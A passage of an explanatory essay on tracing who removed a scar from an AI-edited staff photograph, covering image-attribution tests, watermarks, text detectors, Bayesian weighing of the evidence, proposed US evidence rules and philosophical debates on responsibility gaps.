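The method relies on regularities that the researchers observed in editing tools. A tool gives similar results for prompts with similar meanings, so the method doesn't need the exact prompt. If a tool has already made an edit, asking it for the same edit again changes little. Different tools give noticeably different results. If the suspicious picture didn't come from the original, no tool will produce a close match.

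On images from five research image-editing models, EditTrack correctly determined whether one picture came from the other in 98.3 per cent of cases, and its overall attribution accuracy was 97.6 per cent. The attribution accuracy of a conventional blind classifier trained on the same data was 51.9 per cent. EditTrack was weakest on Step1X-Edit, where it missed one edit in ten.

The test did worse when the responsible tool wasn't among the candidates. The researchers left one editor out of the training and added an answer for "edited by an unseen model". The test chose that answer for 83 per cent of the missing editor's pictures, but also for 21 per cent of the pairs in which neither picture was made from the other. A freelancer whose tool isn't among the candidates therefore couldn't safely rely on that result.

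The unedited pairs in the study were also easier than those in a real dispute. They were different pictures, such as two photographs of similar objects or two frames of a video. None paired a photograph with a hand-retouched copy or with a version that a platform had shrunk. The 98.3 per cent figure therefore does not show whether the test can distinguish an AI edit from manual retouching. The captioning step is also a problem, because a short description of a portrait might well leave out a scar. An investigator could write "remove the scar" into the prompt by hand, but this would build one of the competing hypotheses into the test.

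#### Six commercial systems

Research editors are easier to study than commercial products. In *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models*, Hill (2026) tested six commercial systems on 200 pictures, three times each, and obtained 3,588 usable results. Hill measured how much the content of each result differed from the original and how well the fine structure was preserved. A simple rule then assigned each result to the system with the closest average values.

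This rule was right 51.3 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing. Hill ran two blind methods on the same pictures. One compared each picture with the typical output of each system and was right 37.3 per cent of the time. The other measured how well publicly available model components could reproduce each picture and was right 22.2 per cent of the time.

| System | With the original | Blind, by typical output | Blind, by reproduction |
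| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-image-1 | 69% | 52% | 71% |
| SD3 | 69% | 48% | 32% |
| Qwen Image Edit | 59% | 13% | 11% |
| SDXL | 45% | 62% | 13% |
| Flux Kontext | 41% | 24% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 26% | 26% | 4% |

The blind methods did best on systems that redraw a picture heavily. Qwen, Flux and Gemini, which are trained for editing, stay close to the original and leave little for a blind test to find. They are also the kind of tool a freelance retoucher would choose. Hill's errors mostly came from confusing systems that behave alike, so the test can identify a group of systems more reliably than a single product.

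Three features of the study limit what it can show about real disputes. Hill could not load the components that most of the six systems use, which put the reproduction method at a disadvantage. Every picture came from one of the six, so "none of these" was never the correct answer. Hill also told the systems to reproduce each picture exactly instead of editing it.

However, other methods could do better than 51.3 per cent. Hill used only two measurements and deliberately avoided a trained classifier. Nguyen and colleagues trained programs that recognised the output of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, also called Nano-Banana, almost perfectly, although it was the hardest system to identify in Hill's study. With a few thousand examples from one suspected tool, an investigator could probably train a much better test for that tool.

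### What cropping, compression and platforms do to the traces

Fingerprints are in the finest detail of a picture, which compression throws away first. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss. Many generators work on a compact numerical version of the picture and use a component called an autoencoder to turn it back into pixels. The researchers put a picture through a candidate model's autoencoder twice and measured how the changes differed between the two passes at each level of detail. Pictures from that model show a characteristic pattern.

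When trained on samples from all seven candidate models, the method identified the source of 99.8 per cent of clean pictures. That fell to 87.2 per cent after the pictures had been through Telegram, WeChat or Facebook. Repeated processing did much more damage. For the simpler question of whether a picture came from one given model, the AUC was 98 after one operation, 86 after two and 64 after three. Cropping alone, to five-eighths of a picture's width and height, reduced the AUC to 75.

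The published staff photograph has been through at least three such steps, because the client cropped it and the platform resized and compressed it. An investigator should run attribution tests on the earliest copy that lacks the scar, ideally the file the editor returned. Tests on a copy downloaded from the platform could easily point to the wrong model.

The method also can't distinguish between models that share an autoencoder, as models built on the same base often do. The researchers tested it on generated pictures, so its accuracy on edited photographs is unknown.

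### Reading a watermark

The tests described so far look for traces that models leave by accident. A model's maker adds a watermark on purpose, which makes it easier to read and harder to mistake for something else. A typical watermark is a faint pattern that looks like random noise, and a decoder that knows the pattern checks whether the picture contains it.

A watermark can identify AI-generated images that detectors miss. One image collected by Yu and colleagues, a black-and-white picture of a baby seat fixed to the outside of a car, circulated as a historical photograph. Fifteen of the 24 detectors classified it as real, but the fact-checking site Snopes reported that it carried the SynthID watermark. Sixteen detectors classified an aerial view of a hurricane-damaged hospital in Jamaica as real, but Full Fact reported that it had the same watermark.

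A positive watermark reading points to the company that runs the watermark, which narrows the list of tools. A negative reading shows much less, because most images in circulation have no watermark, as Livne and colleagues observe, and editing can destroy one. When Jiang and colleagues watermarked original photographs and then edited them with AI, the decoder detected the watermark in only about two-thirds of the results, and it failed completely on the output of one AI editor.

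#### Watermarks that identify the user

A watermark can also contain a code for the user's account. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (Guan, Arosemena et al., 2026) proposes a system that signs an identifier for the user with a secret key and hides it in the pixels of each image the user generates. One version divides the picture into 32 segments and adds or subtracts a noise pattern in each, so that every segment holds one bit of the code. A decoder with the same pattern can read the bits back.

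A separate AI model checks each picture and its caption for threats, abuse or disinformation, and the system decodes only the pictures in flagged posts. This would not help the employee in the invented case, because a friendly portrait on a company page looks harmless to anyone who does not know the employee's face. The client would need another way to request a decoding.

An identifier embedded in a picture can help trace an alteration only if the tool's maker takes part, and someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the identifier out. Thirty-two bits are enough for about four billion codes, but somebody has to keep a list that matches codes to people. Even then, the code identifies only an account, which colleagues may share or a stranger may have broken into. If the digital signature covers only the identifier and not the picture, someone could copy a genuine mark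 from one picture to another and incriminate the account's owner.

A hidden identifier reduces the privacy of everyone who uses the tool. Guan and colleagues object that logs kept by AI providers raise privacy concerns and require the provider's cooperation. A hidden identifier has much the same problem, and it also stays with the picture when it is shared. Whoever controls the decoder could change a policy of decoding only flagged posts, and a government might demand access. An anonymous satirist has more to lose from this than a retoucher who works under contract. In a dispute between businesses, the provider's account log would usually supply the same information without marking anyone else's pictures.

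### Text that people and AI wrote together

If two versions of a text exist, a word processor can list every word that differs. It is much harder to tell whether a person or a model wrote the new words.

Text detectors look for statistical patterns in wording, such as how predictable each word is to a language model, or learn from examples how human and AI text differ. Both methods need a fairly long passage, because a few words contain too little information. Many people and many models would write "he made a threatening gesture", for example. Some AI providers can also watermark text by slightly favouring certain words, but detecting this preference also takes many words, and rewriting weakens it.

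Detector scores are also harder to interpret when a person and a model both worked on the text. If a chatbot corrects an article and changes one sentence, a single score for the whole article will mostly reflect the human writer. If it polishes every sentence, the score may indicate AI even though every claim came from the author. Wording and content can have different sources, and a detector measures only the wording. When an officer dictates a detail to Draft One, the model may phrase it, but the claim is the officer's. When an officer restates the model's mistake in their own words, the wording is the officer's but the claim is the model's. In both cases, even a perfectly accurate detector would point the investigator towards the wrong party.

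Jiang and colleagues did not extend their re-editing test to text, which they left for future work. An investigator can try a basic version by giving the same chatbot the earlier draft and the same instruction several times. If the disputed sentence keeps appearing, the chatbot probably introduced it. If it never appears, that is weaker evidence that the chatbot did not introduce it, because chatbots vary their answers and providers update them.

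### What no test of the file can settle

Suppose every test works in the invented case. The scar is in the file the client sent and missing from the file the editor returned. The re-editing test points to one commercial tool, and a watermark identifies the freelancer's account. The client now knows the session and the tool, but can't tell from the file whether the freelancer typed "remove the scar" or "brighten the face". Either prompt could lead the same model to produce the same smooth cheek. The re-editing test is even less able to recover the wording, because it works by ignoring small differences between prompts.

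The file also cannot show who made the alteration. If the freelancer has an assistant, or works at an agency where everyone uses one login, only other records can show which person did it.

Some detectors label the purpose of an edit, which a reader could mistake for evidence of what its maker wanted. The system that Nguyen and colleagues built assigns each edit an "intent", such as misinformation or harmless beautification. They define this as the plausible uses of the edit, "not its author's motive". The reference labels came from two AI models that had not seen the editing instruction. On familiar types of edit, the system matched those labels 64.2 per cent of the time, while always answering "benign aesthetic" would have scored 58.6 per cent. On new types, the system scored 51.2 per cent, and the constant answer would have scored 79.2 per cent.

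An experiment can provide better evidence of whether someone requested the alteration than any analysis of the file. The client can run the original photograph through the same version of the tool fifty times, using the prompt that the freelancer reports. If the scar often disappears, the freelancer's account is believable. If it never does, the account is doubtful, unless the provider has since changed the model or the freelancer has misremembered the prompt.

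## Weighing the evidence against each party

By this stage the client may have a test result, part of a prompt history and three denials, but none of these is enough on its own to establish who removed the scar. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, is the standard way to combine them. It also guards against the common mistake of treating a test's accuracy as the probability that the accused did it.

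### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

The investigator first gives each hypothesis a starting probability, based on everything known before the new evidence. They then estimate how probable the new evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, and multiply the starting probability by this estimate. They divide each product by the sum of the products, so that the results add up to 100 per cent.

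In symbols, H₁ to H₄ are the hypotheses, E is the evidence, and P(E | H₁) means the probability of E if H₁ is true:

P(H₁ | E) = P(E | H₁) × P(H₁) ÷ [P(E | H₁) × P(H₁) + … + P(E | H₄) × P(H₄)]

When comparing only two hypotheses, the total cancels out:

P(H₁ | E) ÷ P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) ÷ P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) ÷ P(H₂)]

The first square bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if H₁ is true than if H₂ is. A ratio of 5 multiplies the odds by five, whatever they were before, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, even if the evidence looks impressive. A missing manifest usually has a ratio close to 1.

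### The staff photograph in numbers

Suppose the client has only the photograph it sent to the editor and the published picture, so all four hypotheses are open and each starts at 25 per cent. The client then runs a test that compares the two pictures and picks one of six editing models. The test picks the model in the editor's software.

Hill's version of this test was right 51.3 per cent of the time. If its errors are spread evenly over the other five models, each wrong answer has a probability of 48.7 ÷ 5, or about 9.74 per cent. The chance of this result is therefore 51.3 per cent if the scar disappeared in the editor's session, and about 9.74 per cent if the client or the platform removed it with one of the other models.

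Next, the client obtains a saved prompt from the editor's account that asks only for sharpening. An editor who wanted the scar gone would probably have typed a request to remove it, but could have used a second account or a repair brush. Under the other three hypotheses, the editor had no reason to mention the scar. As illustrative figures, the chance of finding only this prompt is 0.1 if the editor wanted the scar gone and 0.9 under each of the other hypotheses.

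| Hypothesis | Start | Chance of the test result | After the test | Chance of the prompt | After the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The editor asked for the removal | 25% | 0.513 | 42.0% | 0.1 | 7.5% |
| The editor's software did it unrequested | 25% | 0.513 | 42.0% | 0.9 | 67.1% |
| The client did it | 25% | 0.0974 | 8.0% | 0.9 | 12.7% |
| The platform did it | 25% | 0.0974 | 8.0% | 0.9 | 12.7% |

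The first step can be checked by multiplying 0.25 by 0.513, which gives 0.12825, and 0.25 by 0.0974, which gives 0.02435. Two of each add up to 0.3052, and 0.12825 ÷ 0.3052 is 42.0 per cent.

The test result raises the probability that the change was made in the editor's session from 50 to 84 per cent, because the result is about 5.3 times as probable if the editor's software made the change as it is if one of the others did. The test is right only about half the time, but the size of the increase from 50 per cent depends only on this ratio.

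Even if there is an 84 per cent probability that the alteration came from the session, the probabilities that it was requested and that it was unrequested are each below one half. The same model would leave the same traces in either case, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is exactly 1. A better test wouldn't help, because even a perfect one would put the session at 100 per cent and leave each explanation at 50.

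The prompt does distinguish between them, since it is nine times as probable if the change was unrequested as if the editor had asked for it. It also lowers the probability that the change came from the editor's session from 84 to 75 per cent, because half of the original probability rested on the editor having asked for the removal, which is now much less likely.

### What the figures assume

The calculation assumes that exactly one of the four hypotheses is true, so it doesn't cover a scar that somebody painted out by hand or one that faded in two stages.

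It also assumes that the client and the platform would have used a different model from the editor's. If the client's cropping program runs the same model, the test result is equally probable whether the editor or the client made the alteration, so it gives no reason to suspect one over the other. The result is similarly uninformative if the editor used AI only on the background.

Hill's errors weren't spread evenly either, since most came from confusing systems that behave alike. If the chance of mistaking the client's or the platform's model for the editor's were 25 per cent instead of 9.7, the test would raise the probability that the alteration came from the editor's session to only 67 per cent.

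The 0.1 for the prompt depends on who supplied the record. An editor who could delete entries before handing over the history might well have left only the harmless entry. Raising the figure to 0.5 gives 29 per cent for a requested change and 52 per cent for an unrequested one. A log obtained directly from the provider deserves more weight than the editor's copy.

Multiplying the two pieces of evidence is valid only if they are independent given the hypothesis. A prompt log and a pixel test are probably close to independent, but two detectors trained on similar examples are not, so counting both in full would exaggerate the result.

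The starting probabilities matter as much as any of this. The next table lists the four hypotheses in the same order as before (requested, unrequested, client, platform), with probabilities rounded to whole percentages.

| Starting view | Start | After the test | After the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each hypothesis is equally likely | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 42 / 42 / 8 / 8 | 7 / 67 / 13 / 13 |
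| Each of the three parties is equally likely | 17 / 17 / 33 / 33 | 36 / 36 / 14 / 14 | 6 / 53 / 20 / 20 |
| The client's staff often smooth portraits | 10 / 10 / 70 / 10 | 28 / 28 / 38 / 5 | 4 / 38 / 51 / 7 |
| Software rarely removes scars unasked | 45 / 5 / 25 / 25 | 76 / 8 / 8 / 8 | 26 / 26 / 24 / 24 |

The second row shows that "equal chances" isn't a neutral starting point. Two of the four hypotheses concern the editor's session, so the session gets half of the probability before anyone has looked at the evidence. In the last row, the test and the prompt almost cancel out, which leaves the investigator close to the first row's starting point.

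An investigator can replace some of these guesses with measurements. For example, running the saved prompt repeatedly on the original photograph would test the assumption in the last row. The final account should show what remains uncertain. The editor can check and dispute a claim such as "The test result is about five times as probable if the editor's software made the change." Saying "There is an 84 per cent chance that it was the editor" hides the starting probability and blames a person for something the software may have done.

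### How much proof is enough

Most civil claims require proof that the allegation is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50 per cent. American law requires clear and convincing evidence for some more serious civil allegations, often including fraud. Criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts generally refuse to put numbers on the two higher standards, but commentators often suggest about 75 per cent for clear and convincing evidence and 90 per cent or more for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

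The standards differ because the harm done by each kind of mistake differs. Let p be the probability that the accused is responsible, *a* the harm of blaming an innocent party and *b* the harm of letting a responsible one go. The expected harm is (1 − p) × a if the accused is blamed and p × b if they are not, so blame is the less harmful choice only when p is greater than a ÷ (a + b). If the two mistakes are equally bad, this threshold is one half. If punishing the innocent is ten times worse, as in the English jurist William Blackstone's maxim about ten guilty persons escaping, the threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91 per cent.

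For the staff photograph, it matters exactly what the client alleges. "The scar disappeared in the editor's session" is more likely than not both before and after the prompt, at 84 and 75 per cent. "The editor removed the scar on purpose" never gets past 42 per cent and falls to about 7. An angry email can easily slide from the first allegation to the second. (Whether a court may divide damages in proportion to such probabilities is a question of liability law.)

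### Can statistics be enough?

Some philosophers and judges would object to holding the editor responsible even at 84 per cent if the figure came only from statistics. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the classic example in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A rodeo has 1,000 spectators but only 499 paid, and there are no tickets to show who did. The organisers sue one spectator picked at random. It is more likely than not, at 50.1 per cent, that this person got in without paying, yet almost everyone thinks the organisers should lose. If that probability were enough, they could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

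A Massachusetts court faced a similar problem in *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945). A driver said that a bus had forced her off the road at night, and the defendant was the only company licensed to run a bus line on that street. The court held that this evidence wasn't enough to send the case to a jury, even if the mathematical chances somewhat favoured her claim, because another operator's bus could have been there.

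There are several explanations of what is missing. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that evidence must be causally connected with the particular event, as an eyewitness's memory is, but a company's market share is not. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) asked whether the evidence would have been different if the accused were innocent. The rodeo figures would be the same whether or not this spectator had paid. The three also argued that if courts relied on the figures alone, people would have less incentive to pay for a seat, because paying would not protect them from being sued.

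The opposing view is that all evidence is probabilistic. Eyewitnesses make mistakes, often more than one time in ten, and a court that prefers an unreliable eyewitness to strong statistical evidence will decide more cases wrongly. A DNA match is persuasive only because of statistics about how rare the profile is.

The invented case contains both kinds of evidence. "Freelance retouchers remove most of the scars that disappear from staff photographs" would be a bare statistic, and it would count against a careful freelancer as much as a careless one. The model test's result, by contrast, comes from traces in this picture and would probably have been different if the client had removed the scar, so it meets both tests as evidence about the session. It fails the second test as evidence that the editor asked for the change, because the result would have been the same if the editor hadn't. The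 25 per cent starting figures are a way of expressing ignorance, not statistics, and a finding that depends heavily on them is weak whatever the final number is.

### What courts do with this evidence now

An American court asks separately whether a digital exhibit is authentic, meaning that it is what the party offering it says it is, and whether any conclusion a machine produced from it is reliable.

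The bar for authenticating evidence is low. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an item needs only enough support for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, and states have similar rules. In *State v. Amyda*, the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a conviction for sexual abuse that rested partly on a video whose digital history the police couldn't establish. The victim had recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. The defence pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this recording (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*). The Canadian Judicial Council similarly advises judges not to accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists, but not to dismiss it without considering it either (Lee, 2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About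 AI and Deepfake Evidence*).

#### Proposed Rule 901(c)

The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has a draft rule for such disputes, and the May version appears in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item, wholly or partly, must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. The other side must then persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from a witness who recognises the scene would ordinarily not be enough at that stage, since a good fake can fool someone who was there.

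Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, has proposed a list of facts that could support the first step. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that the list includes missing metadata, a missing native file and gaps in the chain of custody. A missing manifest might therefore help a party open an inquiry, although its likelihood ratio is often close to 1. That seems acceptable for the first step, provided that judges don't also rely on the missing manifest in the second.

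The rule would do little for the main dispute over the staff photograph, because everyone agrees that the published picture is altered. The September draft also exempts a deepfake offered as proof that it is a deepfake. But the rule could matter for the supporting records. If the editor produced a screenshot of the prompt history and the client called it an AI fabrication, the client would need some evidence of that before the editor had to prove anything.

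The committee has not approved the draft, and in May it saw no need to amend Rule 901 for now. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed federal judges, and only 15 of the 931 who responded had seen a party challenge a recording or photograph as a deepfake. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, still thinks courts have sufficient tools, according to Starling Lab (2026).

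The survey counts only the fakes that somebody challenged. Brinsa describes a Texas indictment that rested on fabricated audiovisual material from an informant. Apparently no forensic examination caught the fabrication, though nobody has established that AI made the material. The legal scholars Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier make a more basic objection (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, 2026). They argue that the rules leave authenticity to judges and juries on the unstated assumption that people can tell genuine media from synthetic.

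#### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 707 concerns the second question and is closer to the client's problem. Rule 702 already requires an expert witness who relies on a model test to show that the method is reliable. But the client's office manager might run the test and simply repeat the answer in court. The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin argues that no rule squarely prevents this kind of testimony (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

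The first draft of Rule 707 would have applied the expert standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to a timeline from the law firm Proskauer. Another firm, Baker Botts, counted more than 70 written comments. Most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad, so the committee narrowed it to artificial intelligence. The revised version, included in Furman's report, would require the party offering the output to give notice and, ordinarily, to have an expert.

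The committee didn't advance this version either. It decided in May to first consult technology experts at its autumn meeting, and any new text would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest start more than three years away. Officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

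Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what other people told them, to statements by AI. Courts could then use the rule's existing exceptions to sort good AI evidence from bad. The committee thinks the rule probably doesn't fit AI statements, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

The draft note to Rule 707 is useful even if the rule never takes effect, because it lists what a judge should ask. One question is whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case. The 51.3 per cent test would do badly on that question, because Hill didn't try it on retouched portraits. Other questions are what records the system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce the output, so the client should save the test's version, settings and full results.

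### A journal that did not name its contributor

Editors, employers and clients make accusations without any of these rules. On 3 December 2026 a literary magazine apologised for publishing a piece that it was "very confident" AI had generated. In *We Got Hosed*, The Martello Journal (2026) explained that three days earlier anonymous tipsters had sent a detailed analysis of one contributor's work, which had recently won many awards. The editors ran the published piece through two commercial detectors, Pangram and Winston, and both gave a 100 per cent probability that it was AI-generated. The detectors also flagged it when the editors tested it alongside human writing.

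The contributor denied wrongdoing but had no notes or drafts to show, and suggested that a grammar checker might have contributed to the result. The editors were not persuaded, but they decided not to name the contributor because they weren't experts and the accusation could damage a career.

The evidence that software shaped the wording is strong, but probably weaker than the editors thought. They argued that false results from two detectors across so many tests should be "astronomically unlikely", given advertised error rates well below 1 per cent. That would follow if every test were independent, but a writer whose natural style triggers a detector once is likely to trigger it again, and perhaps the other detector as well. The number of writers the tipsters checked before they found this one also matters, because a detector that wrongly flags one text in 200 would produce about ten false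 accusations from 2,000 honest submissions.

The grammar checker is a harder case, and it raises the same problem as the sharpening prompt. If the contributor wrote the piece and a program then rewrote its sentences, the detectors could correctly flag the wording even though the contributor didn't have AI write the piece. More tests of the same kind can't show whether AI wrote the piece or only reworded it if both produce the same result. Drafts could, but many honest writers don't keep any, so their absence counts only slightly against the contributor.

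The threshold formula supports the editors' decision to withhold a name. Naming the wrong person could end a career, while withholding a correct name did the magazine little harm, because it could apologise and tighten its rules anyway. If the first mistake is 19 times as bad as the second, the accuser needs to be 95 per cent certain. The editors also found that their guidelines hadn't explicitly prohibited AI submissions, and that they hadn't settled whether grammar checkers were acceptable. It was therefore unclear what offence a named person would have committed. They kept the piece online, although the contributor had asked them to withdraw it.

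Their restraint harmed other people. They disclosed that the piece was written work in the *Equivocation* edition and that its author had recently won awards, which leaves a fairly short list. Any other writer in that edition who fits the description is now under suspicion but has no accusation to answer.

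## Moral responsibility when the maker stays unknown

Suppose the client can get no more records than it had in the worked example, which left a 67 per cent chance that the editor's software removed the scar unrequested and a 7 per cent chance that the editor asked for the removal. The employee still wants to know who did this. The client has to decide whom it can fairly blame, and what each party owes the employee if it can't fairly blame anyone.

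### Control and knowledge under each hypothesis

Most accounts of blame require control and knowledge. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias counts people as responsible only if they know the relevant facts about their actions and can freely choose between alternatives. In *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), the political theorist Dennis Thompson similarly treats people as responsible for what they cause unless they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance excuses someone only if they had no good reason to know better. An editor who doesn't know that the scar has gone because they never looked at the finished portrait should have known.

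| Hypothesis | Who had control | What they knew or should have known | Who is to blame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The editor asked for the removal | The editor | That the scar would disappear | The editor, and the client if its instructions invited this |
| The editor's software removed it unrequested | The editor chose the tool and returned the file; the developer chose how the tool behaves | Whatever a careful look at the face, or a fair test of the tool, would have shown | The editor or the developer if careless, otherwise perhaps nobody |
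| The client removed it | Whoever cropped or edited the picture | The same as for the editor | That employee, and anyone whose job was to check |
| The platform removed it | The staff who chose the processing settings, though none of them saw the picture | That smoothing and shrinking can erase small features | The platform, if it should have warned its users |

Averaging the verdicts in the last column would be a mistake. The editor either deliberately altered someone's face or didn't, and a 7 per cent chance of having done it doesn't make the editor 7 per cent guilty. The client can ask this editor to keep better records on the next job, but it has no grounds for resentment because it doesn't know whether the editor did it.

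The client can make more progress by asking who passed on the portrait without comparing it with the original than by asking who removed the scar, which may be impossible to answer. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, points out that perhaps no individual caused all the environmental damage of an oil spill, although particular people did skip the usual precautions when drilling the well. The client has only the first and last copies of the photograph, so it can't yet say whether the editor failed to compare them. It can say that none of its own staff compared the published picture with the original before the complaint arrived, which was a minor fault under all four hypotheses.

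### The problem of many hands

Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), named the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it can be hard, even in principle, to identify anyone who is morally responsible for the result. People usually respond by blaming the person at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility. If only the organisation is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did.

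In Thompson's cases, many people each add something and the harm comes from the combination. The photograph is mostly a different problem, because under each of the four hypotheses the change happened at one stage, and the difficulty is finding out which. The scar that fades in two stages is closer to Thompson's cases, because each step was harmless alone and no single person removed the scar.

Thompson also shows that an inquiry can itself obscure who was responsible. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame. It described management failures by saying that information "was not shared" and analysis "was not pooled", so a reader who wanted to redesign the agencies couldn't tell whose job had gone wrong. A client that announces "the image was altered during processing" makes the same mistake, because even if it doesn't want to punish anyone, it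 needs to know who did what to prevent a repeat. Thompson's remedy is to name particular people to oversee the process from now on, so that everyone knows whom to blame next time. He admits the irony that this involves more people.

#### Nissenbaum's barriers

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied Thompson's idea to computers in 1996 and described three further barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits all four barriers for machine learning.

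| Barrier | What it might look like in the photograph case |
| --- | --- |
| Many hands | The editor, the client, the platform and several software companies all affected the picture |
| "Bugs" | The developer calls the smooth cheek a glitch of the kind that all software has |
| The computer as scapegoat | The editor or the client says "the AI did it" and leaves it there |
| Ownership without liability | The developer sells the tool under terms that disclaim responsibility for its output |

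Machine learning has made the excuse about bugs more believable, because a developer can truthfully say that image models are statistical and all make some errors. But Cooper and colleagues note that the boundary between unavoidable and careless errors moves as tools and norms improve. A few years ago, a tool that removed a scar unasked might have counted as a surprise. After the public complaints about smoothed faces on YouTube and iPhones, a developer who sells a portrait tool without testing for such unrequested changes is careless.

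Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet is one cause of the harm, but it has no intentions. She also thought that once people find one explanation for a harm, they tend to underrate the role humans played. Saying "the AI did it" can have this effect even when it is true, as it probably is for the photograph.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. The manufacturer transfers control to the operator by describing in a manual what the machine will do. Someone who burns down the house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode.

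Machines that learn disturb this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The operator didn't decide this, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it because the lift had changed its own settings after delivery. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible, and that society must either give up such machines or face a responsibility gap.

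Matthias's argument fits an image editor less well. The editing model usually doesn't keep learning while a freelancer uses it, so the developer can run the version it sells on thousands of portraits, including scarred ones, and count how often a request for more brightness changes a face. The developer still can't predict the result for a particular portrait. Matthias dismissed such statistics because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run well doesn't guarantee that any one of them will. He is right about the single lift, but blame rarely depends on foreseeing the particular case. Thompson argues that an executive need not have foreseen which subordinate would skip which procedure, because some kinds of failure are common enough that any competent official should take precautions against them. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts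 if the manual doesn't properly warn of the dangers.

The comparison with the candle resolves most versions of the photograph case. If the developer warns in the documentation that the tool may redraw faces, an editor who uses it on a portrait has accepted the job of checking the face. If the developer promises there that the tool will change only the brightness, the missing scar is like the exploding candle, and the developer is responsible.

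A true responsibility gap remains only if the change was too slight for a careful person to notice and nobody had reason to expect it, even after sensible testing by the developer. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) examines unforeseen harms, but being unforeseen would not be enough to create a gap here, since a harm can be unforeseen because nobody bothered to think about it.

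If half of the unrequested removals would escape a careful look, and nobody had reason to expect the change in a fifth of those, the chance of a true gap in the editor's session is 0.67 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 7 per cent. The half and the fifth are both guesses, and a half is high for a scar on a face. Similar accidents could have happened at the client or the platform, which would raise the total somewhat. Even so, in most of the remaining cases a complete record would identify someone who was careless or worse, so the client very probably faces an evidential gap.

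### Do responsibility gaps exist at all?

Several philosophers think that even the remaining 7 per cent poses no special problem. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argued in 2017 that a responsibility gap requires both a harm with no culprit and a situation in which it seems fitting to hold someone responsible. If the people who made or used a machine ignored a risk, they are responsible in the ordinary way. If they took proper care, the harm was an accident, and people have always coped with accidents. Matthias's own example supports this view. He says that when a remotely controlled vehicle falls into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost, and he doesn't find this troubling.

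In 2019, Johannes Himmelreich questioned the claim that nobody has control over the harm autonomous weapons do. A commander who decides whether to send a robot controls whether the harm happens, even if the robot's later movements are unpredictable. Similarly, an editor who can reject a generated portrait controls whether it leaves the studio. This seems right to me about control, but it makes knowledge more important, because the power to reject a picture is useless to someone who cannot see what is wrong with it.

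Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues more broadly that the ways people hold one another responsible are flexible enough to cover new technology. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also concludes that autonomous AI causes no gap. In the case of the photograph, these arguments mostly succeed against the idea that AI makes blame impossible. They are less help to the employee, who may reasonably want more than to be told that the removal of a scar from a public portrait was an accident like any other.

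Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, explain what that something might be. They think that the debate has treated several problems as one:

- A culpability gap exists when everyone has a valid excuse. This is Matthias's gap, and they trace it back to bureaucracies and corporations, long before learning machines.
- A moral accountability gap exists when people can't explain their actions to each other. The editor can say why they clicked "brighten", but perhaps nobody can say why the cheek came out smooth.
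- A public accountability gap exists when citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. It doesn't arise for a private client, but it would if a police force couldn't say where a sentence in a Draft One report came from.
- An active responsibility gap exists when people who design or use AI don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the means or motivation to fulfil it.

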